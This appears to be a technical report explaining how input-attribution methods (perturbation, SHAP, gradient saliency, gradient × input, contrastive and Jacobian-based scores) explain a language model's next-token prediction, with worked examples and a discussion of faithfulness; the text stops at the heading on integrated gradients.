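# Explaining a single language-model prediction from its prompt: gradient-based and vector-based attribution, and how they differ from internal methods

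## What it means to explain one prediction from the prompt

Input attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for its role in that output. For a language model, the input is a prompt and the output is usually the next word. Given the prompt "The artist lives in Berlin, the capital of", a model will very likely predict "Germany". Attribution methods try to determine from the model itself which words of the prompt mattered to that prediction. A reader would naturally guess "Berlin" and "capital", but from their own knowledge of geography and English. The model may have predicted "Germany" from "Berlin" alone, because "Berlin" and "Germany" so often appear together in text.

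Researchers have proposed dozens of such methods over the past decade. Gradient-based methods differentiate the output with respect to the input to measure how strongly the output responds to each token. Vector-based methods split the vectors, or lists of numbers, that the model computes along the way into one share per input token. Both kinds operate on the arithmetic of the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models, so this report explains that arithmetic first.

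### From tokens to "Germany"

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If each word and the comma make one token, the Berlin prompt has nine. The model swaps every token for its embedding, a vector of *d* numbers fixed during training. From then on each position in the prompt has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. In the notation of Luo and Specia (2024), in *From Understanding to Utilization*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, the vector at position *i* after layer *l* is

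$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

where $a_i^l$ is the output of the layer's attention part and $m_i^l$ the output of its feed-forward part.

Attention moves information between positions. It runs in several parallel heads, and in each head the model multiplies every position's vector by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key measures how well the two match. The softmax function turns these dot products into positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output at a position is the weighted sum of the values, mapped back to *d* numbers by one more matrix. A position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. In the Berlin prompt, only the position of the final token, "of", can draw on all nine tokens, and the prediction comes from the vector at that position.

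The feed-forward part processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes attention as mainly routing and combining information across positions, and the feed-forward layers as often transforming features and retrieving facts. A normalisation step before each part rescales the vector to keep its size steady. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "of" by an unembedding matrix to get one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

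Most of this computation is addition and matrix multiplication. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) therefore writes the logits as a sum, with one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward layer and one for the original embedding. Dividing the "Germany" logit among the nine tokens would be simple arithmetic if the whole network were linear, but the attention weights depend on the prompt, the feed-forward layers contain a nonlinear function, and normalisation divides each vector by a quantity computed from that vector. Much of the difference between attribution methods is in how they handle these nonlinearities.

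Gradient-based methods use the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input. A derivative is the rate at which an output changes when one input number changes by a tiny amount, and the gradient is the list of all those rates. Each token enters the model as *d* numbers, so the "Germany" logit has *d* derivatives for "Berlin", another *d* for "capital", and so on. One backward pass through the network computes them all. A gradient-based method must then condense each token's *d* derivatives into a single number, for instance by taking the length of the vector they form.

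### Scores, and the plainest way to get one

An attribution score is a number representing how much one input token contributed to, or could change, a chosen output. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes that some methods give signed scores, which are positive for tokens that raised the prediction and negative for tokens that lowered it. In the Berlin prompt, "Berlin" might have a large positive score for "Germany", while "The" might have a score near zero and some other word might have a small negative score.

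The most direct way to get such numbers is to delete a token and run the model again. This is leave-one-out:

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here *f* is the chosen output, such as the probability of "Germany", and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without token *i*. If the probability is 0.9 with the full prompt and 0.2 without "Berlin", the score of "Berlin" is 0.7. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied this idea to single dimensions of word vectors and to hidden units, as well as to words.

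Leave-one-out is attractive because it needs no theory of the network, but deleting words can make the prompt unnatural. Removing "Berlin" leaves "The artist lives in, the capital of", and the model's behaviour on that text may have little to do with its behaviour on the real prompt. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, describe a related failure in which a model stays highly confident although the shortened input has become nonsense. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid deletion by averaging the probability of the response over every token that could fill the slot, weighting each token by how probable the model makes it given the words on both sides. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability with the actual token and this average. "Berlin" would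 then be compared with other plausible fillers, many of them presumably capital cities.

Redundancy is a separate problem that better replacements do not fix. If either of two tokens in a prompt is enough to produce the answer, removing just one leaves the answer unchanged. Leave-one-out therefore gives both tokens a score of zero, even though the answer disappears when both are removed.

Two well-known perturbation methods, LIME and SHAP, deal with this by removing tokens in combination. LIME masks random subsets of tokens, runs the model on each altered prompt, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with more weight on the prompts closest to the original; the coefficients of the linear model are the scores. SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory. It measures what a token adds to a subset of the other tokens, and averages that over all subsets:

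$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

In the redundant case, where the output is 1 if at least one of the two tokens is present and 0 otherwise, SHAP gives each token exactly one half. *Usable XAI* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists the model runs each method needs: *N* for leave-one-out on a prompt of *N* words, one per altered sample for LIME, and $2^N$ for exact SHAP. Exact SHAP therefore takes 512 runs for the nine tokens of the Berlin prompt and more than a billion for thirty tokens, so users rely on approximations. A simple gradient method needs one forward and one backward pass to score every token for a single predicted word.

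Luo and Specia wrote in 2024 that attribution research had come to put less emphasis on perturbation because it takes a lot of computation and its reliability is doubtful. But companies that sell access to their models through an interface generally don't provide gradients or attention weights, which is why *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses black-box scoring. People without a model's weights have to use perturbation or a method built on it, since gradient-based and vector-based methods both require the weights.

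### How surveys divide the field

Luo and Specia divide explanation methods into local and global analysis. Local analysis concerns a model's prediction for one input. It includes the dissection of individual transformer blocks, as well as feature attribution, which they divide into perturbation-based, gradient-based and vector-based methods. Global analysis concerns the knowledge or linguistic properties that a model's hidden vectors encode. It includes probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to read a property off those vectors, and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the network's computation into parts a person can understand.

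Their account of the vector-based family rests on one equation. At any layer, the hidden vector at position *i* is a sum of contribution vectors, and every token of an *N*-token prompt supplies one:

$$x_i^{l} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} x_{i\Leftarrow k}^{l}$$

The Berlin prompt has nine such vectors for the position of "of", and a method can score each token by the length of its vector. It is hard to choose the nine vectors so that each one can properly be credited to its token, and the nonlinear steps allow more than one choice.

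Other surveys classify the methods differently. Zhao and colleagues have no vector-based family. Besides perturbation and gradient methods, they list surrogate models, such as LIME, and decomposition methods, which pass the output score back through the layers. They treat explanations from attention weights separately. Ferrando and colleagues distinguish methods that locate the input tokens or model components responsible for a prediction from methods that decode the information in a representation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sort methods not by family but by five mathematical choices, including how to define a feature's absence and which reference input to compare against. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Their scheme is the least intuitive of the three, but it is probably the most useful when two methods disagree about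 the same prompt, because it focuses on the choices that could have caused the disagreement.

The distinction between local and global explanations is also less firm than it seems. Barez and colleagues describe query-level circuit discovery, which traces how internal features interact to produce the output for one prompt. This work is local because it explains a single prediction, but its results describe the inside of the model. To predict what kind of answer a method will give, it is more helpful to look at whether it explains the output in terms of the prompt or internal features than at whether it is local or global.

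### External answers from internal arithmetic

An external explanation is stated in terms of the prompt's tokens. An internal method produces findings about the model's own representations or components: directions in its vector space, features, attention heads, or circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a computation together. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, says that attribution finds which inputs matter, circuit analysis finds which components compute the output, and probes find what information a layer encodes.

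Gradient-based and vector-based methods count as external because of the form of their result, which here is a score for each of the nine tokens. Both still need the model's weights and a record of its intermediate values. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) places attribution among the methods that treat the model as a black box, which fits its examples, SHAP and LIME, but not methods that differentiate through every layer or split every hidden vector. A high score for "Berlin" doesn't show whether the model first looked up the country Berlin belongs to or merely completed a familiar phrase, and that gap is the main argument for internal methods.

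Gradients can be used for both external and internal explanations. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of methods for interpreting the inner structure of networks, leaves input attribution outside its scope but notes that researchers have used the same gradient techniques on internal neurons. The gradient of the "Germany" logit with respect to the embedding of "Berlin" supports an external explanation, while the gradient of the same logit with respect to a neuron in the middle of the network supports a finding about that neuron. The kind of explanation therefore depends on what the technique assigns scores to, which can't be determined from its name alone.

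### Faithful or merely convincing

Suppose a method gives high scores to "Berlin" and "capital". Most readers will find this convincing, but their agreement is very weak evidence that the model relied on those words. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its prediction. The literature had often conflated the two, but an explanation can have either without the other. If the model relied on an odd cue such as the comma, a faithful explanation would look wrong to nearly everyone.

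Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will mistake it for the model's actual reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, even though every score would be meaningless. So an explanation that helps people do a task well isn't necessarily faithful.

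Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation matches the model's process, because if they already understood the process they would not need the explanation. Annotators' marks showing which words *ought* to matter have the same problem. Had the model answered "France" to the Berlin prompt, an explanation of that mistake would be at least as valuable as one of the right answer, and the annotators' marks would not help to test it. Tests of faithfulness use the model instead, for example by removing the top-scored tokens and measuring the change in the output. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simplifies, so some counterexample will nearly always turn up, and it is more practical to ask whether a method is faithful enough for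 a given model, task and kind of input.

### Sensitivity and contribution

We can judge whether a set of scores is faithful only relative to a specific question, and "how much did this token matter?" can mean at least two things. It can refer to sensitivity, which is how a small change to the token would affect the output, or to contribution, which is the share of the output that came from the token.

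*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) illustrates the difference with money. One investment returns 1.05 for each unit put in and the other returns 10. The sensitivities are just those rates, and they show where the next unit should go. But put 100,000 into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, and the first has produced 105,000 of the total while the second has produced 10,000. The ranking has turned round. (The paper's names for the two are "local" and "global" attribution, which have nothing to do with Luo and Specia's use of the same words.)

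The difference between sensitivity and contribution is starker in a nonlinear case. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks in geoscience, uses the function $\sin(X_1)+\cos(X_2)$. When both inputs are zero, the output is 1. The derivative is 1 with respect to $X_1$ and 0 with respect to $X_2$, so by sensitivity only the first input matters. But the sine term is 0 and the cosine term is 1, so the whole output comes from the second input. Sensitivity is also measured in output per unit of input, while contribution is measured in units of output.

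*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) classifies methods for language models by whether they measure sensitivity or contribution. The plain gradient measures sensitivity. Multiplying the gradient by the token's embedding estimates contribution, as does a more elaborate method called integrated gradients. Both notions are awkward to apply to text. Sensitivity concerns an infinitesimal change in the embedding of a word such as "Berlin", but no other word's embedding is that close. Contribution requires comparing the real input with a neutral baseline, and it is not obvious what a neutral word would be. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no single set of scores can satisfy both notions, even in weakened forms.

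People who consult attribution scores often want to know what would happen if they edited the prompt, but contribution scores are an unreliable guide to that. In the redundant prompt, each of the two tokens has a share of one half, yet deleting either one alone changes nothing. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading attributions as causal effects, and the Bau Lab page recommends checking a high score by intervention. In the Berlin prompt, that means replacing "Berlin" with "Paris" and seeing whether the model now predicts "France".

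## Deciding what the scores should explain

Attribution scores also depend on which output they explain. For example, the language model GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) shows that this prediction has several explanations. If the scores explain "barking" on its own, the last token of the prompt, "from", usually scores highest. If they explain why the model preferred "barking" to "crying", "dog" stands out, because crying is not typical of dogs. If the alternative is "walking", the important token is "stop", which suggests that the dog is doing something unwelcome.

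All three explanations can be faithful. The token "from" rules out most of the vocabulary because it all but requires a verb ending in "-ing". But "crying" and "walking" also end in "-ing", so "from" can't explain why the model chose "barking" over either of them.

### Logit, log-probability or probability

The simplest explained outputs are the predicted token's logit, its probability and the logarithm of that probability. Each token *c* has its own logit $z_c$, but its probability $p_c$ depends on the logits of all the tokens, because softmax divides by a sum over the whole vocabulary:

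$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A prompt token can therefore make "Germany" more probable just by lowering the logit of a rival. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how the rivals enter the derivative with respect to an input number *x*:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c \sum_i (\delta_{ic} - p_i)\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}$$

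Here $\delta_{ic}$ is 1 when *i* is the predicted token and 0 otherwise. Dividing by $p_c$ gives the derivative of the log-probability, and because the probabilities add up to 1, the result can be rearranged:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial x} = \sum_i p_i\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}\right)$$

So the log-probability compares the predicted token with every rival at once, and the likelier rivals count for more.

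An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the model has a vocabulary of only three tokens and, after the Berlin prompt, gives "Germany" a probability of 0.90, "Europe" 0.08 and "France" 0.02. Suppose each prompt token has a single derivative for each logit. The first three rows of the table are made up, and the other four follow from them.

| Derivative of | "artist" | "Berlin" | "capital" |
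|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Germany" | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Logit of "Europe" | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Logit of "France" | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Log-probability of "Germany" | 0 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Probability of "Germany" | 0 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Logit of "Germany" minus logit of "France" | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Logit of "Germany" minus logit of "Europe" | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If the scores explain the logit of "Germany", "Berlin" matters most, and "artist" matters as much as "capital". If they explain the log-probability of "Germany", "capital" matters most because it lowers the logit of the main competing answer, and "artist" scores zero because it raises all three logits equally. If they explain why the model didn't answer "France", only "Berlin" matters.

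The probability and the log-probability rank the tokens identically here, as they always do for a plain gradient, because their derivatives differ only by the factor $p_c$. The rankings can differ in methods that combine gradients from several inputs, because $p_c$ varies from one input to the next. In a preliminary test on an image classifier, Lerma and Lucas found that the choice between the two made a visible difference only for a method that collects gradients along a series of inputs.

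The "artist" column illustrates a general weakness of single logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily without changing any of the probabilities. They conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem by altering an image classifier in this way. The change badly distorted the heatmaps computed from logits but did not affect the classifier's probabilities or the heatmaps computed from them.

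When the model is almost certain of its prediction, other tokens have almost no probability, and the derivative of the predicted token's probability is close to zero for every prompt token, however much the prompt contributed to that certainty. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but they accept that logits may work better for methods prone to vanishing gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) supports logits more strongly, reporting that they gave better localisation than probabilities for both gradient-based and integration-based methods. The flaw that Srinivas and Fleuret identified may do little harm in models that nobody has tampered with, but this is not guaranteed.

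The difference between two logits avoids both problems. Anything added equally to all logits cancels out, and there is no softmax to flatten the derivative.

### Why "barking" and not "crying"

Contrastive attribution uses this difference as the explained output. The user picks a foil, which is the token the model might have predicted instead, and differentiates the target's logit minus the foil's logit with respect to each prompt token's embedding $x_i$:

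$$g_i = \nabla_{x_i}\left(z_{\text{barking}} - z_{\text{crying}}\right)$$

Yin and Neubig turn each vector $g_i$ into a score by adding up the absolute values of its entries or by taking its dot product with $x_i$. The dot product gives the contrastive form of gradient × input. They also define a contrastive version of erasure, which replaces a token's embedding with zeros and measures the change in the difference. For gradient × input, the contrastive score is the token's score for "barking" minus its score for "crying", so it needs no new method. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) had already applied the idea to text classifiers, showing that the explanation of why a classifier labels someone a dentist changes depending on whether the alternative is an accountant or a surgeon.

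To test whether contrast helps, Yin and Neubig used BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in which a small change makes one sentence ungrammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the plural "teenagers" rules out "herself". Yin and Neubig wrote rules to find such evidence for five grammatical phenomena, and checked how high each method ranked it for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar model from 2021. One of their measures, the mean reciprocal rank, is 1 if the evidence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

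On average the contrastive versions ranked the evidence higher, but the results varied by sentence type and model. For gradient × input on GPT-2, contrast raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.50 to 0.86 for "themselves", and improved it in all seven sentence types where the evidence stood about two or more tokens before the target. It lowered the rank in all four types where the evidence usually stood right next to the target. In one of these, where a word like "that" must agree with the noun after it, the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.98 to 0.60. Plain gradient × input tends to favour the last token anyway, so it probably gets such cases right for the wrong reason. On GPT-Neo, contrastive gradient × input did worse on eight of the eleven types. The test also assumes that the models rely on the evidence a grammarian would point to, so it measures whether the explanations are plausible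 rather than whether they are faithful to the model.

Yin and Neubig then ran a user study with ten graduate students in machine learning. The students saw a prompt, two candidate tokens and usually an explanation, and guessed which candidate GPT-2 had preferred. Across 4,000 answers, they were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. Making erasure contrastive raised accuracy from 63.1% to 64.6%. These gains are small. When GPT-2's own prediction was wrong, which is when an explanation would be most useful, accuracy with either contrastive method was 52%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

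Yin and Neubig's last experiment is the best argument for choosing the foil with care. They explained predictions of common words against 10,000 foils and grouped the foils that gave similar explanations. Female pronouns formed one group when the target was "he", and inanimate nouns formed one when the target was "man". The foil therefore determines which of the model's many distinctions the scores describe, such as gender in the first case and animacy in the second.

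Later work on classifiers found less benefit from contrastive scores. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared them with ordinary scores for three older models trained to classify texts. With two classes, the two sets of scores were almost identical, as expected with only one alternative. With five or eight classes, the rank correlation between them was 0.88 to 0.99 for RoBERTa, 0.70 to 0.86 for GPT-2 and 0.38 to 0.79 for T5. People marked an average of four words when explaining a label in contrast to another, instead of eight, but both kinds of model scores matched their marks about equally well. The scores differed more when the model was less sure of its answer. Eberle and colleagues think contrast is more useful for models that generate text, which choose among tens of thousands of alternatives.

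*Contrast-CAT* (2025) also reports that a contrast improves attributions for text classifiers, but it contrasts the model's internal activations for the input with those for other inputs. The method works best when those other inputs belong to a different class. Its results don't show whether a foil token helps.

In the most realistic test so far, many failures lacked a usable foil. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected failures of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks and explained the logit of the first wrong token minus the logit of a correct alternative, the foil. Substituting the foil had to put the model back on course. Only 17% of failures on GAIA2, a benchmark of long agent tasks, passed all the filters, along with about 20% in coding, 21% in instruction following and 41% in mathematics. The most common obstacle was the lack of a suitable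 foil, which excluded about two thirds of the failures in agent tasks and instruction following.

Having a foil mattered more than which foil it was. In 12 cases Tan and colleagues tried three other plausible foils, and on average 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same. In most of the usable cases outside mathematics, they judged that the scores revealed what had gone wrong. For example, a model with 0.6 billion parameters was told to write without commas and wrote one anyway. The scores showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against the comma, whereas in a 4-billion-parameter model it clearly had. These judgements are somewhat subjective, since the two annotators agreed on only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, before they discussed their categories.

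### From one token to the whole distribution

Contrast works less well when there is no natural foil. A translator can often phrase a sentence in many acceptable ways, so we learn little about the translation by explaining an arbitrary choice between two of them. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) offers a single formula that covers one token's logit, the whole distribution and the model's confidence.

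Their method starts from *y*, the final hidden vector at the last position, after normalisation, which the unembedding matrix *W* turns into logits. For each prompt token *t*, the Jacobian $J_t$ is the matrix of derivatives of every entry of *y* with respect to every entry of that token's embedding. The user chooses a direction *v* among the model's hidden vectors, and the token's influence score is

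$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^{\mathsf T} J_t \rVert_2$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the ordinary length of a vector. If someone nudges the embedding by a small distance $\varepsilon$, *y* can move along *v* by at most about $\varepsilon$ times this score. The score is therefore a measure of sensitivity. Computing the full Jacobian would take *d* backward passes, one for each entry of *y*, but the score needs only one. The program holds *v* fixed, computes the single number $v^{\mathsf T}y$, and differentiates it with respect to all the embeddings at once.

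To explain a single token, Liu and colleagues set *v* to that token's row of the unembedding matrix. Then $v^{\mathsf T}y$ is the token's logit, so the score in this version, called Semantic Scope, is the length of the plain logit gradient. It therefore has the weakness Srinivas and Fleuret described. Subtracting the row for "crying" from the row for "barking" would give a contrastive version.

The whole distribution is harder to explain. The natural measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's original distribution and its distribution after a nudge $\delta$ to a token's embedding. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so it is at its minimum when $\delta = 0$. Every first derivative of a smooth function is zero at its minimum, so the gradient of the KL divergence at $\delta = 0$ would give every token in every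 prompt a score of zero.

Liu and colleagues get round this by using the curvature at the minimum, which shows how fast the divergence grows as the nudge gets larger:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\delta) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T} J_t^{\mathsf T} F J_t\,\delta, \qquad F = W^{\mathsf T}\left(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^{\mathsf T}\right)W$$

*F*, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the distribution responds when *y* moves in each direction. Computing curvature normally requires second derivatives of the whole network, but here those terms vanish because they are multiplied by a first derivative that is zero. This leaves only the ordinary Jacobian and a matrix computed from the probabilities and *W*. The part in brackets contains the derivatives of softmax, so a change that raises all logits equally contributes nothing.

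Fisher Scope sets *v* to the leading eigenvector of *F*, the direction in which a small movement of *y* changes the distribution most. For LLaMA-3.2 1B, that direction accounted for only about 37% of the total sensitivity on average. But when Liu and colleagues used 256 directions, which takes 256 backward passes, the scores did marginally better in a removal test.

To explain confidence, Temperature Scope sets *v* to *y* divided by its length. Lengthening *y* without changing its direction multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which makes the distribution sharper. The score measures how strongly each token can change that length, but not how the token affects confidence by changing the direction of *y*. Liu and colleagues recommend Temperature Scope for forecasting series of numbers, where about twenty neighbouring values may all be plausible and Semantic Scope would explain only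 one of them.

Liu and colleagues tested the three versions on six models, using 1,000 passages each from LAMBADA (stories whose final word depends on the wider context) and IWSLT2017 (German sentences with English translations). They replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured the change in the correct token's log-probability, where a larger drop is better. The baselines were gradient × input and integrated gradients, which averages gradients at points between an all-zero prompt and the real one.

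| Model | LAMBADA, best baseline | LAMBADA, best Scope | IWSLT2017, best baseline | IWSLT2017, best Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −1.28 | −1.32 | −1.04 | −1.09 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −1.12 | −1.17 | −0.77 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.72 | −1.86 | −1.36 | −1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 | −1.55 | −1.12 | −1.20 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −1.56 | −1.67 | −1.36 | −1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −1.70 | −1.81 | −1.34 | −1.20 |

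A Scope won by a statistically significant margin in ten of the twelve settings. On translation, the comparison was inconclusive for Qwen2.5 1.5B, and integrated gradients clearly won for Gemma-3 4B. That loss disappeared when Liu and colleagues replaced tokens with padding instead of zeros, so it may depend on how the test removes a token. Many of the winning margins are small. The table also slightly favours the Scopes, because it compares the best of three Scopes with the best of two baselines. Still, Fisher Scope alone had a better average than both baselines in eleven settings.

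Among the Scopes, Fisher or Temperature always scored best, never Semantic. This is surprising because the test measures the log-probability of one particular token, and neither Fisher nor Temperature Scope uses that token's identity. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that affect the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on. If so, explaining the distribution is a sensible default when nobody has a specific alternative in mind.

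### One number per token, word or sentence

Even after we choose which output to explain, how we reduce each token's *d* derivatives to one number can change the ranking of the tokens. In an invented model with two-number embeddings, token A has embedding (2, 1) and gradient (3, −4), and token B has embedding (2, 2) and gradient (1, 1).

| Reduction | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm of the gradient (sum of absolute values) | 7 | 2 |
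| L2 norm of the gradient (length) | 5 | 1.4 |
| Sum of gradient × embedding (dot product) | 2 | 4 |
| L2 norm of gradient × embedding | 7.2 | 2.8 |

Token A ranks first under every norm, but token B ranks first under the sum. The norms are never negative, so they can't show whether a token supported "barking" or opposed it. Yin and Neubig left their gradient-norm method out of the user study partly for this reason. The sum keeps the sign, but positive and negative entries can cancel, so a token with large entries may score near zero.

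All the scores in the Jacobian Scopes comparison were L2 norms, including those for gradient × input, which many other researchers compute as a signed sum. An unsigned method may give a high score to a token that lowers the correct answer's probability. Removing that token makes the answer more likely, which counts against the method. The results therefore don't show how Fisher Scope compares with signed gradient × input.

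Readers usually think in words or sentences rather than tokens. For a word made of several tokens, they can add the tokens' signed sums. If the two pieces of a word have scores of 0.5 and −0.4, the word's score is 0.1. Eberle and colleagues took the maximum over the pieces instead, which would give 0.5 here and hide the negative score. Gradient norms shouldn't be added. If two pieces have L2 norms of 3 and 4, a small change of fixed total size spread over both can have an effect proportional to 5, the square root of 9 + 16, rather than 7, the sum of the norms.

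Summing token scores over a sentence favours long sentences, while averaging them dilutes a single decisive word. Larger units can still reveal patterns that are hard to see token by token. Tan and colleagues split their instruction-following prompts into the instruction, the rest of the request and the answer so far. On average, the instruction clearly counted against the wrong token in the larger models, but not in the smallest one. They also left out special tokens, such as the marker at the start of the text, before rescaling the scores, because these tokens often get very large scores whatever the prompt and would make the other tokens' scores look negligible.

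### What to record

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attribution scores. One motive is disagreement between methods: in earlier work that they cite, the median rank correlation between different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The checklist builds on their five mathematical choices, and not every method involves all of them:

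- the value function, which defines what it means for a token to be absent;
- the reference input with which the method compares the real one;
- the path between the two, if the method collects gradients along the way;
- the distribution of altered inputs, if the method samples them;
- the conservation rule, if the method passes a fixed total back through the network.

For classifiers, Sarpong and Commey explain the logit of one class. For a language model, the output to explain is a further choice, which the record should state as a formula, with the position in the text and the exact target token. For a contrastive explanation, the record should also give the foil, the reason for choosing it, and the probabilities of both tokens, because a comparison with a foil that the model would almost never produce is rather artificial. To reproduce the scores, readers also need to know how each vector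 was reduced to one number, whether the sign was kept, how tokens were merged into words, and which tokens were left out before rescaling. For the dog prompt, the core of the record could be a single line: "logit of 'barking' minus logit of 'crying' after 'from'; gradient × input, summed over embedding dimensions; signed; one score per token".

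## Gradient scores: saliency, gradient × input and integrated gradients

For a chosen output, such as the logit of "Germany" in the Berlin prompt, one forward pass and one backward pass give a gradient vector for each of the nine tokens. Gradient-based methods differ in how they turn these vectors into scores and in how many inputs they compute gradients for.

### Saliency

The simplest score is the size of the gradient, or saliency. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, developed it for image classifiers by analogy with a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but it behaves almost linearly for small enough changes to its input. If $\delta_i$ is a small change to the embedding $x_i$ of token *i*, then

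$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_i g_i\cdot\delta_i, \qquad g_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x)$$

so the gradient $g_i$ plays the part of the weights, and saliency measures sensitivity. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute derivative among a pixel's three colour channels. For a token, people usually take the L1 or L2 norm of the whole vector.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied saliency to sentiment classifiers built from recurrent networks, the standard design for text before transformers. For "I hate the movie", all three of their networks had high saliency at "hate". But for "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", saliency in the simplest network was concentrated on the second clause and almost absent from the first. Yet this network correctly classified the sentence as very negative and confidently classified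 the second clause alone as positive, so it must have relied on the first clause despite that clause's low saliency. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for highly nonlinear networks.

### What multiplying by the input adds

Gradient × input estimates contribution rather than sensitivity, by taking the dot product of each token's gradient and embedding:

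$$s_i = g_i \cdot x_i$$

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, describe the multiplication as a way to account for the magnitude of the input. The linear approximation above gives it a more exact meaning. Setting $\delta_i = -x_i$ for one token, and leaving the others alone, gives

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = 0) \approx g_i\cdot x_i$$

Gradient × input estimates how much the output would fall if the token's embedding became a vector of zeros. It approximates leave-one-out with little compute, but it assumes that the slope at the real embedding stays the same all the way to zero. In a nonlinear network, the slope can change over that distance.

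Even when each score correctly estimates the effect of setting its input to zero, the scores may not add up to the output. For example, if $f = x_1x_2$ and both inputs equal 1, both derivatives are 1, so both scores are 1. Setting either input to zero does reduce the output by 1, but the scores add up to 2 and the output is 1.

### Saturation

Both methods fail when the output has levelled off. The standard example uses the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero:

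$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$, the input accounts for the function's entire value of 1, because the value at $x=0$ is 0. But the derivative at $x=2$ is zero, so saliency and gradient × input are both zero.

Redundant text can produce the same effect. Suppose either of two tokens is enough to produce an answer. We can write this as $f = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, where each variable is 1 if its token is present and 0 if it is absent. When both tokens are present, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $1-x_2 = 0$, and the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is also 0. Gradient × input therefore gives both tokens a score of zero, as leave-one-out does.

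### Integrated gradients

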